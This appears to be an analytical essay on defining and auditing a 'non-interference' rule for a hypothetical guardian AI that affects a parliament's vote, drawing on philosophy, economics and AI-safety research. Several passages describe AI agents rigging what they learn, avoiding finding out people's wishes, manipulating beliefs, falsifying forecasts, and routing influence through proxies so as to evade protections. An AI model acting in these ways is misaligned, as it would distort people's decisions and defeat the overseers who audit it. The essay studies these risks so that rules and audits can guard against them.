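In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton makes the reflecting person an adviser to his actual self. A+ is a person, A, given complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

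Sunstein and Thaler applied a version of this idea to public policy. They think a nudge, which steers people without forbidding anything, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which picks the route after the driver picks the destination.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the most ambitious version. It proposes that a superintelligence first work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, then act on that wish where different people's wishes agree. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". He wants the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, because nobody grows up in isolation.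 That is also a good reason to let the members talk during their month.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain someone's volition to her as she is now. A member who would say "I didn't know it ignores measles" and change her vote is a short distance from her reflective decision, while one who would change it only after ten years of moral philosophy is much further away. Yudkowsky thinks people who help each other should keep to short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept that. He allows a superintelligence to go further, but mainly to heed warnings. An incomprehensible future self's objections might be worth listening to, but its demands deserve much less trust. The 60% figure depends on only a short distance, so it is far more believable than a forecast of what humanity would want after centuries of growth.

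### How a silent guardian scores

Unlike the other baselines, which measure what changes when the guardian is absent or behaves differently, a reflective baseline measures how far a decision is from a good one, whatever caused the gap. If an accounting error made the programme look twice as expensive and lowered the chance of renewal from 60% to 30%, the reflective baseline would still show a gap of 30 points, even though the guardian didn't cause it.

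A guardian that leaves a mistake alone can therefore score worse than one that corrects it.

| What the guardian does | Chance of renewal | Gap from the reflective decision, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 30% | −30 |
| Answers members who ask what it covers | 33% | −27 |
| Publishes a statement of what it does not cover | 45% | −15 |
| Campaigns until the chance reaches 60% | 60% | 0 |
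| Campaigns until the chance reaches 70% | 70% | +10 |

This matches a common intuition that a guardian able to correct the measles mistake in a sentence should do so. Every other baseline needs a separate duty to speak, or a default that includes speaking, to give that result.

But the table also shows why this baseline is dangerous to use as a limit. If a clause allowed a gap of at most ten points, the honest statement would breach it, while either campaign would comply. The guardian could even run its campaign on frightening photographs, because the gap depends only on where the vote ends up. A clause that used this baseline would need a separate rule about how the guardian may influence people. Otherwise, it would reward the guardian for steering them, as a clause based on a world without the guardian would.

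### Asking people afterwards

An auditor might prefer to wait and ask people whether they are glad about what happened. Sunstein thinks this works well when people have a clear preference beforehand. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but forgets, and he is glad when his doctor's text messages remind him. Asking afterwards also works for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit and finally does because of the pictures on the packet.

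Judging an influence by whether the person approves afterwards works badly when the influence creates the preference. Suppose Mary's insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If it had enrolled her in an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have preferred that one. She would approve either way, so her approval doesn't show which plan the insurer should choose. Sunstein himself mentions the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. As Carroll and colleagues point out, an AI can influence which version of a person does the judging.

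Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how many people know they lack self-control. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had some self-control issue. In his reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) objects that the question covered any issue, however small, and began with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who choose to restrict themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a panic button that locks a gambler's account, and gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week. A parliament could do something similar by asking the guardian in advance to remind it, before every health vote, of what the guardian doesn't cover. Such a request would be better evidence of what members want than anyone's guess about what they would want on reflection.

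Recent studies of chatbots suggest that approval at the time is a poor guide to later judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

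Users reacted differently to different kinds of mistake. In about 50 cases, they sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many regretted it at once, with reactions such as "It wasn't me". In about 50 others, users came to believe conspiracy theories or similar distortions and often acted on them. Most of these users kept believing them. An auditor who counted regrets would have caught many of the messages but few of the false beliefs, because most users who held those beliefs hadn't noticed they were mistaken. Sharma and colleagues could see only what users told Claude in the same conversation, so some users may have changed their minds later.

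The same would happen in the parliament. If there is a 20% chance of a serious outbreak, there is an 80% chance that nothing will happen to make members regret dropping the programme, whether or not dropping it was sensible.

Longer studies can lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI but could survey only 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but people who regret using a service may be especially unlikely to answer questions about it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI for discussing personal problems, or to no AI. The effect in the title built up over time, so a user could hardly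 have taken it into account when rating a single answer.

People's immediate judgment still has some value. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Members of parliament might similarly reject a poor argument from the guardian, but a silent guardian gives them no argument to assess.

### When more knowledge changes the question

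The disease-surveillance programme exists to find out where infections are. Members with full information would already know this, so they would vote to drop the programme. If "full information" is taken literally, the reflective baseline would therefore be near 0%, and the guardian would appear to have saved the programme.

This is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which the philosopher Robert Shope identified in 1978. A theorist imagines someone in ideal conditions to find out what is true of her, but those conditions change the thing the theorist wanted to know. Railton's adviser is meant to avoid this. Railton notes that A+ wouldn't want more information for himself, because he already has it all, but might well want A to want more. Likewise, all-knowing members could advise their real, less informed selves to keep the programme. According to *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons,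 and the Conditional Fallacy*, David Sobel also prefers an adviser, because he fears losing the reasons that a person has only because she isn't ideal.

The adviser may not completely solve the problem. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), describes a man, A, whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was. His ideal self, A+, shares the desire. When A+ imagines being in A's position, he imagines having become much stupider, so he would want to die, although A's mind hasn't declined at all. The post gives two repairs. The first ties the desire to A's actual abilities, so that A+ wants only that A never become stupider than A is now. In the second, A+ supposes that he is A and always has been.

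Either repair would probably work for the parliament. The auditor can also avoid most of the problem by giving the imagined members only information that real members could have, as with the 60% figure. Railton accepts that some disturbance will remain, since even asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences. He concludes that claims about people's interests need a "perturbation theory", an account of how the measurement alters the result, but he does not consider such claims hopeless.

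### Lives that nobody can compare

Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know from experience what all of a person's possible lives would be like, because experiencing some lives requires not having lived others. Someone who remembers an epidemic can't also know how it feels never to have thought about one. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but she would need to recall them all to compare them.

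Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati thinks that fully appreciating a life takes a certain kind of personality. An adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of complete insensitivity would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them.

Rosati also doubts that people would have reason to care what such an adviser wanted. The adviser needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt, but a person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by the adviser's wishes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a similar worry about Yudkowsky's proposal. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how patterns on a simulated grid will develop. If the hunter-gatherer learned enough to share the scientist's interests, it is unclear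 why those interests should count as the hunter-gatherer's own.

Norlin replies that these arguments work only against *full* information. If the adviser knows just what the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. This reply is enough for the vote, because a member doesn't have to experience every possible life to understand that the guardian ignores measles. It is much less convincing for a decision such as whether a country should have a guardian at all. That decision means comparing a protected way of life with a more self-reliant one, and after twenty years few people would know both well.

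### When there may be no settled answer

A reflective baseline assumes that people would want something definite once their mistakes were gone. Economists who make this assumption often try to "purify" people's preferences by removing the effects of bias and ignorance. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no good reason to believe that the inner agent exists. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* agrees that purified preferences conflict with the evidence, since people often construct their preferences only when they have to choose. It defends a different standard for judging whether people choose badly.

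Sunstein and Sugden argue about this using the example of a patient named Thomas. If his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing an operation, he chooses to have it. If the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, he refuses. Sunstein thinks Thomas will be content in either case. Sugden answers that the contentment may not last. Just before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses what he could lose by having it, and wish he had refused. Thomas's judgment depends on how someone presents the facts, so it can't determine how they should present them.

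The order of arguments can matter too. Railton hopes to reach A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on what A wants. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the outcome, and calls that a big "if". Suppose the members would, on reflection, have a 52% chance of choosing renewal if they heard about costs first and a 68% chance if they heard about measles first. The 60% is then the average of the two, and whoever sets the agenda can change the chance of renewal by 16 percentage points without lying.

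Sunstein's partial answer is that people's own judgments can rule out some options even if they don't select a single best one. He also suggests looking at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. An auditor could therefore treat the reflective baseline as a range from 52% to 68% and measure the gap from the nearer end.

| What the guardian does | Chance of renewal | Gap from the range, in points |
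|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 30% | −22 |
| Publishes a statement of what it does not cover | 45% | −7 |
| Campaigns until the chance reaches 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Campaigns until the chance reaches 70% | 70% | +2 |

Silence still breaches a ten-point limit, but the honest statement now complies. The range is useful as long as it is fairly narrow. If different orders gave results anywhere from 10% to 90%, the range would rule out almost nothing, and Sugden would be right that there was no underlying preference to find. For such cases, Yudkowsky advises leaving options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable, and letting the attempt fail "visibly and safely" if those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate.

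### Reflecting with a guardian in the background

The 60% applies to members who reflect in a world that contains the guardian. They might instead reflect in a world where nobody ever built it. Members in that world already favour the programme, so suppose reflection would raise the chance of renewal only from 80% to 85%.

| | Without further reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built the guardian | 80% | 85% |
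| The guardian exists and keeps silent | 30% | 60% |

Using 85% as the baseline would be a mistake. It would count against the guardian even if members had sensibly adjusted to being protected.

Comparing all four figures splits the guardian's effect into two parts. The guardian's existence lowers the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points, but it would lower it by 25 points even among members who had thought the matter through. Those 25 points are reasonable reliance. The other 25 arise because the guardian makes the members' judgment worse, widening the gap between what they do and what they would do on reflection from 5 points to 30. Comparing only with the guardian-free world can't separate reliance that people would endorse from reliance based on a mistake.

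The auditor can't fully remove the guardian's influence from the members' reflection. The members need to know about the guardian to decide well, but knowing about it may make them reflect less carefully because they expect it to rescue them from a bad decision. Twenty years of protection may also have changed their values. If they have come to care less about running their own defences, the 60% already includes that change, and a reflective baseline that starts from their present values will never reveal it.

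### When the guardian works out the answer

Parliaments can't deliberate for a month before every vote, so the guardian would probably predict what people would decide on reflection. It might then be judging its own conduct by its own forecast. It could distort the result by changing what people would decide on reflection, or by reporting that decision incorrectly.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) address the first danger in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which studies an agent that has to learn its goal while acting on what it has learned so far. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent recommends. Banking scores 10 and medicine scores 1, so a child who wants the highest score has a reason to get the answer "banker". Whether the child can do so depends on what the parents would reply.

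| What the parents would reply | What the child can do by choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Only find out the answer |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Change the answer, but not its odds |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Pick the answer |

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter:

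P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history), summed over the possible worlds

The history is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they can't change which goal is right in that world. Parents meet this condition only if they agree.

A weaker condition, called unriggable, is that no policy can change the goal the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible answers. Parents who answer independently meet this condition, since the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But the condition doesn't prevent all manipulation. Suppose, for example, that a chess program will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins. The odds of being rewarded for a white win are still one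 half, but the program can now succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier.

An agent that can rig what it learns may also avoid learning. In one experiment on a small grid, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The ordinary agent avoided asking them, stayed undecided between the two careers and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the goal their answer would have given it. A guardian could likewise avoid finding out what members think about measles.

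The remedy is to make the goal depend on a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximize whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. But if the instruction refers to what somebody *would have* written had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope. In the experiment, an agent with this kind of counterfactual goal accepted that it should become a doctor and scored 0.9.

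The guardian's goal could be what members would have decided after a month's reflection if the guardian had never started. Nothing it does now could change that answer. But in that world reflection gives 85%, the figure that ignores reasonable reliance. Armstrong and colleagues' method also works with any other fixed policy in place of switching the agent off, so the goal could instead be what members would have decided with a guardian that stops catastrophes and otherwise keeps silent, which would give 60%. Someone still has to choose that policy, so a reflective baseline that the guardian can't influence includes a default-policy baseline.

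The method also has a problem if people can modify it while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that such a learning process is almost certainly riggable. If a parliament kept the right to redefine "reflection", the guardian would have a reason to influence how the parliament used that right.

An uninfluenceable goal also doesn't guarantee that the guardian's forecast is accurate or honest. An auditor could test the forecast by having a panel of citizens reflect for a month without the guardian's help. With 101 members voting independently, as before, the chance of renewal rises from 30% to 60% if each member's probability of supporting it rises only from 47.4% to 51.3%. To make that difference of 3.9 points as large as two standard errors, the panel would need about 670 people who closely resemble the members.

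Since panels are expensive, the auditor could require a sealed forecast for every vote and then test one vote in ten, chosen at random. If a guardian falsified 20 forecasts, the chance that none of them would be tested is about 12% (0.9²⁰).

It would be easier to check the facts behind a forecast than to simulate a parliament. Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus's advice merely reflects those facts. Similarly, the case for keeping the programme rests largely on whether the guardian stops measles outbreaks and whether members believe that it does. We could answer the first question from hospital records and the second with a short survey.

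## Definitions based on power, intent or process

Every baseline so far requires an estimate of a decision that nobody made. Other definitions are meant to avoid this by relying on what the guardian could do, what it is aiming at, or how it affects people's thinking. If one of them worked, an auditor could judge the guardian without imagining a different world.

### The master who never interferes

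Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think that a person's freedom depends on the power others have over her, whether or not they use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. Republicans think these slaves are unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, the slaves would be fairly free, and one who learned to keep his master in a good mood would become freer, which republicans find absurd.

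According to the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, an agent dominates someone's choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. For example, an employer who could fire an employee for her political remarks may let her say what she likes at election time, but she is still speaking with his permission, even if she never finds out about his power. He must know about it himself, though, because Pettit thinks someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere isn't really able to.

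A guardian that can stop any pandemic could presumably also stop a vote. It therefore has standing power over the parliament, meaning that it can change the parliament's decisions even if it never does. By Pettit's definition, the silent guardian dominates the members, and would dominate them even if they were certain to renew the programme. This definition captures a real worry that measures of difference can miss, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the guardian played any part in the chance of renewal falling to 30%.

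The guardian can't end its domination by behaving better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans want to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob restricts her choices, but on her terms, so he doesn't dominate her. A parliament that could switch off the guardian at a day's notice would at first be in a position similar to Andrea's. After twenty years, using the switch would expose the country to dangers that its own defences no longer cover, so the parliament would have much less real control.

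Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a superintelligence's lack of any wish to boss people around could be as solid as a physical barrier. Republican theorists such as Pettit deny this. Their critics, beginning with William Paley in 1785, argue that non-domination is just an obscure name for being secure against interference. If the critics are right, a guardian that is certain never to interfere with votes doesn't threaten the members' freedom, whereas for Pettit it does, because the members depend on its goodwill, however reliable that is.

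### Whether anyone could escape domination

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. A slave might have three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. He would still depend on their goodwill and be wise to flatter them. Everybody who lives among other people is in much the same position, because a few neighbours could always join forces against one person. The state can protect people from their neighbours, but the citizens need enough power to resist the state, and citizens with that much power can overpower any individual.

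If nobody can overrule a guardian AI, it dominates everyone. If a committee of operators can overrule it, people depend on the committee, and if a majority of citizens can, the minority depends on the majority.

One reply is that only a single agent can dominate. Simpson discusses a test from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Under this test, B dominates A if B would succeed in interfering with A after deciding to, with everything else kept fixed as far as possible, including what everybody else wants. None of the three kind masters would succeed, because the other two would refuse to help. The guardian would succeed unless the operators were ready and able to stop it.

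This test is also a counterfactual, and its baseline is the actual world with one agent's will changed. That baseline is much easier to work with than a world that has gone twenty years without a guardian. An auditor could check part of the answer by testing the off switch.

Pettit also requires only adequate security, not complete protection. People have enough if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social norms sometimes provide this without the law. A rich man may leave his neighbours alone because he doesn't want to be ostracized. This makes freedom among people seem achievable after all, but it is less reassuring about a guardian, which might not care about being ostracized.

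Deciding what counts as interference again requires a norm-based baseline. Kolodny thinks that interference either invades someone's body or property or leaves her with worse choices than she is entitled to, and Pettit considers this close to his own view. To know whether the guardian interferes by withholding a statement about measles, an auditor must therefore know whether the members were entitled to one.

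### An intervener who never has to act

The neuroscientist in Lewis's discussion of causation, who would have controlled Jones but never needed to, resembles Black, an intervener in Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969). Frankfurt's point was that although Jones could only have done what Black wanted, he seems fully responsible, because he decided by himself and Black played no part.

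Suppose the guardian would block any vote to build a plague weapon, but the members don't know this. They reject the weapon because they think it is monstrous. They deserve full credit, although the result would have been the same if they had wanted to build it. By Pettit's standard they are unfree, but this doesn't contradict Frankfurt, since people can be responsible for a choice made under someone else's power.

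Jones doesn't know about Black either, and the case changes if he does. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *24.231 Ethics* discusses another of Frankfurt's examples, in which someone has openly threatened Jones. On Frankfurt's view, the threat excuses Jones only if it is what motivates him. If he acted for his own reasons and the threat made no difference to him, he is still responsible.

If the members know that the guardian would block the weapon, some may reject it on principle and others because voting for it would be pointless. The laboratory director resembles the second group, because she gives up her virus study expecting the guardian to stop it. The guardian has shaped her decision without acting, whereas an intervener she did not know about would not have affected it.

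This suggests that an auditor could ask why each person acted as they did. In the vote on the disease-surveillance programme, many of those who want to drop it would say that the guardian makes it redundant. Nobody has threatened them, so they are fully responsible for their votes, but the guardian's presence is part of their reason. But if a member mentions both the cost and the guardian, the obvious way to find out which mattered is to ask how she would have voted without one of them, which again requires a baseline.

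### Measuring how much a platform could change

Computer scientists have turned the idea of unused power into something measurable. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in the people who use it:

P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over participants u of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

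Here z(u) is what participant u does under the platform's current behavior, z_f(u) is what she would do if the platform took action f, dist measures how much the two differ, and E is the expected value. For a video site, z(u) might be the number of hours she spends watching radical content.

The formula adds up changes in individuals, so opposite changes don't cancel. In the earlier example where a warning to 100 members added 60 votes, the average change is 0.6 if only 60 members switched and 1 if all of them did.

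Present conduct is the baseline here, but someone must still choose which alternative actions to include. The parliament can count as one participant, with z equal to 1 if it renews the programme and 0 if it doesn't. The expected change is then at least the difference between the chance of renewal under present conduct and the chance under the alternative. If the silent guardian's only alternative is a campaign that raises the chance from 30% to 70%, its performative power is at least 0.40. If it could also resign the night before the vote, which would raise the chance to 95%, its performative power is at least 0.65.

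So the silent guardian has a lot of performative power, although its silence has no influence compared with its own default. But the definition doesn't fully capture its presence effect, because the members' current votes already reflect twenty years of protection. Counting resignation among the guardian's possible actions only brings back the baseline in which it disappears overnight.

Competition can also hide a presence effect. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that two firms offering perfect substitutes can have no performative power at all. Something similar could happen with two identical guardians. If either resigned, the members could still rely on the other, so neither resignation alone would change the vote. Even so, the country might have dropped its programme because the guardians were there.

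Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested the idea on web searches. They took their question from a European competition case in which Google was fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. For five months, 85 people used a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

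Swapping the first two results reduced the original first result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a relative fall of about 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. In searches that normally show a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and adding the box and advertisements above it reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with a page that had neither change. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone.

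The experiment has an explicit baseline, a reference action a₀, which is Google's usual page. People may click the first result partly because they have learned to trust Google's ranking, and they bring that trust to every version of the page. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore measured what Google could do with that trust, but not how Google's existence had changed the way people look for information.

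### Using people as a means

A non-interference clause might instead forbid the guardian from using people's decisions as a means to its goals. Researchers make this precise with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's action affects other things and finally its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses an earlier definition of an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over something if being able to set it independently would change how much reward the agent could get. A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the action through that thing to the reward.

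For a guardian whose reward depends on preventing serious outbreaks, one path is:

what the guardian says → what members believe → whether the programme continues → how serious outbreaks become → reward

Farquhar and colleagues call something like the members' beliefs "delicate". Nobody can easily specify which beliefs the guardian should promote, and deliberate pressure on them could do harm. The proposed solution is a path-specific objective, which ignores any reward the agent gains through the delicate part of the world:

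score of action a = expected reward if the agent does a, but the delicate part is as it would be after the default action

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes time, so the reward is only 1. The short path would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river and then take the short path.

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score |
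|---|---|---|
| Barge the person into the river, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |

The path-specific score of barging is 0 because the agent calculates as if the person were still on the path. Clearing the way gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent calculates from the new situation and takes the short path. It adapts to changes in the person's position without having a reason to cause them.

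The same method would stop the guardian from campaigning for the surveillance programme. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an outbreak, and the guardian loses 10 points if one happens after the country has dropped the programme. Campaigning raises the chance of renewal from 30% to 70% but loses the guardian 0.1 points. With the ordinary objective, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4 if it stays silent and 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 = 0.7 if it campaigns.

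| How the guardian calculates its loss | If it keeps silent | If it campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Path-specific objective, with silence as the default | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Path-specific objective, with the yearly report as the default | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A default is still necessary, but the choice of default matters less than it did when an auditor measured the shift in the vote. Under either default, the campaign subtracts 0.1 points and adds nothing. But the default can still distort the guardian's plans. In the last row, the guardian assumes that the programme has a 45% chance of renewal when the real chance is 30%, so it might store too little vaccine until it sees the result of the vote.

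Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to set the default. The most principled is to work out how the delicate part of the world would develop if the agent followed a trustworthy policy. If that is too difficult, designers can estimate how that part usually develops or assume it stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues admit that designers usually can't learn the required effects over several steps from experiments, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

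### When unintended effects are large

This method removes a motive for changing people but doesn't prevent the change. It is safe only if the delicate part of the world is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

Their own simulation of a news recommender lacked stability, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. An ordinary recommender therefore gradually changed users' tastes. Path-specific objectives slowed the change with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

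Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. Such stability is much less plausible when everyone has lived with the same guardian for twenty years. No influence of similar size pushes the members in the other direction, and the guardian lowered the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points without trying to.

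An auditor using this definition would clear the silent guardian as long as it wasn't keeping silent in order to affect the vote. The auditor would also clear it if, to discourage terrorists, it regularly showed on television how quickly it can stop an outbreak, and many members concluded that the country no longer needed its own programme. That conclusion would be a side effect, even if the guardian predicted it exactly. The guardian would then be like James, the cafeteria manager who knows what his arrangement will do and happily leaves it in place.

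In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman also objected that an agent may get around the protection on a state if something else carries the same information. In their example, an AI chooses opponents for new players of an online game, and its reward depends on what the players buy. Its designers tell it to ignore any gain from changing how highly players rate each weapon. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive mace rates the mace more highly, but also learns how to use one. These two changes always occur together in the AI's data, so it can predict the player's purchases just as well from what the player has learned. It therefore still has the same reason to choose the opponent with the mace.

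A guardian that had to ignore gains from changing members' beliefs might similarly learn to predict votes from newspaper coverage and try to influence the coverage instead. Designers could protect newspapers too, but they would have to find every such substitute, and a capable guardian might find ones they had missed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future research.

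### Bypassing people's judgment

Accounts of manipulation often focus on how an influence works. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum described manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Persuasion gives a person reasons she can assess, and coercion openly leaves her with no acceptable alternative. Manipulation bypasses her judgment without her noticing. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues found that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

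The silent guardian doesn't manipulate anyone by these standards. The members know it exists, and most of those who want to drop the programme are reasoning from a true premise, that the guardian stops pandemics. Their mistake about measles weakens their reasoning, but the guardian didn't cause it. The verdict is less clear if the guardian knows about the mistake and keeps silent because the mistake suits its plans.

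This approach avoids estimating how the vote would have gone without a guardian, and it would rightly forbid many of the worst things a guardian could do. But to say that something bypassed a member's judgment, an auditor needs some idea of how that judgment works without interference, which is close to a reflective baseline. The word "hidden" also suggests a counterfactual test, since an influence that depends on secrecy should stop working once the person learns about it. In the parliament's case, telling the members exactly what the guardian covers might remove the 25 points of its effect that come from faulty reasoning, though the 25 points that come from reasonable reliance would remain.

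The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that any precise definition of manipulation would work. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People say that Bob manipulated Ahmed because they trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as the start of a causal chain, but Ahmed's wishes have causes too, including his biology and what other people have told him.

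This picture becomes less useful to an AI as the AI gets better at predicting people. If a guardian knew how likely renewal was after silence, a public statement or a campaign, it could still choose silence, but it could hardly think of that as leaving the result entirely to the members.

Byrnes also does not expect an AI's wish to avoid manipulation to restrain it much. People tend to call the same influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't, and an AI could excuse its own influence in the same way. An AI that was indifferent to what people end up believing would not face this temptation, but it would be bad at explaining anything difficult. To teach the members about measles, for example, the guardian would have to care whether they understood.

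A commenter on the essay argued that a capable mind probably has to divide problems among several parts, which must somehow avoid manipulating one another. If so, there may be a natural concept of non-manipulation that nobody has stated yet. Byrnes replied that human brains don't really consist of separate parts with their own goals. People keep the larger goal in mind while working on a smaller one, so he saw no new solution there.

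His argument is strongest against definitions that depend on whether a choice was ultimately someone's own. Courts punish fraud without settling what free will is, and a clause could likewise forbid the guardian from lying to members or threatening them. This rule would prevent Bob's kind of influence without requiring a complete theory of manipulation. It would still allow the guardian to influence the vote by keeping silent, since silence is neither a lie nor a threat.

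## Writing a non-interference rule when the baselines disagree

Definitions based on power, intent or process also need a baseline, so whoever writes the clause must choose one or combine several. The table compares the parliament's vote with each of the main candidate baselines. In every row, the guardian actually keeps silent and the chance of renewal is 30%.

| Baseline | Chance of renewal in the baseline | Shift, in percentage points | What the comparison measures |
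|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built the guardian | 80% | −50 | What building it changed |
| Operators switched it off the night before | 95% | −65 | What losing it now would change |
| It follows a default policy of silence | 30% | 0 | Whether it departed from its policy |
| It publishes a report or statement that its policy or duty requires | 45% | −15 | What it withheld |
| Members reflect with full information | 60% | −30 | How far the vote is from a well-considered one |

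These figures are consistent because they measure different things. But if a clause says only "do not influence votes", an auditor can choose which comparison to use after seeing the results.

### Applying every baseline at once

A cautious drafter who applied the ten-point limit to all five baselines would create a rule that no probability of renewal could satisfy. The probability would have to be at most 40% to stay within ten points of the 30% baseline, and at least 70% to stay within ten points of the 80% baseline.

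A guardian can obey a limit of L points only if the highest and lowest baselines are at most 2L apart. Here they are 65 points apart, so the limit would have to be at least 32.5 points, and at that limit only a chance of exactly 62.5% complies. Without the switch-off baseline, the smallest workable limit is 25 points and the only compliant chance is 55%. The guardian would have to campaign to reach either figure, since an honest statement gets the chance only to 45%. The rule fails for a guardian that everybody knows, though it works well for a lobbyist few members have heard of, because her baselines are all close together.

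Under the opposite rule, a shift would count as a breach only if it exceeded ten points under every baseline. This would allow any chance of renewal from 20% to 100%, because each is within ten points of at least one baseline. The guardian could therefore campaign until renewal was certain. Averaging the five baselines gives 62%, but a shift from that figure would be hard to interpret.

### What every version of a person would accept

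Carroll and colleagues look for agreement in a different place, among the versions of a person that an AI could bring about. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every cognitive state θ that some policy of the AI could produce

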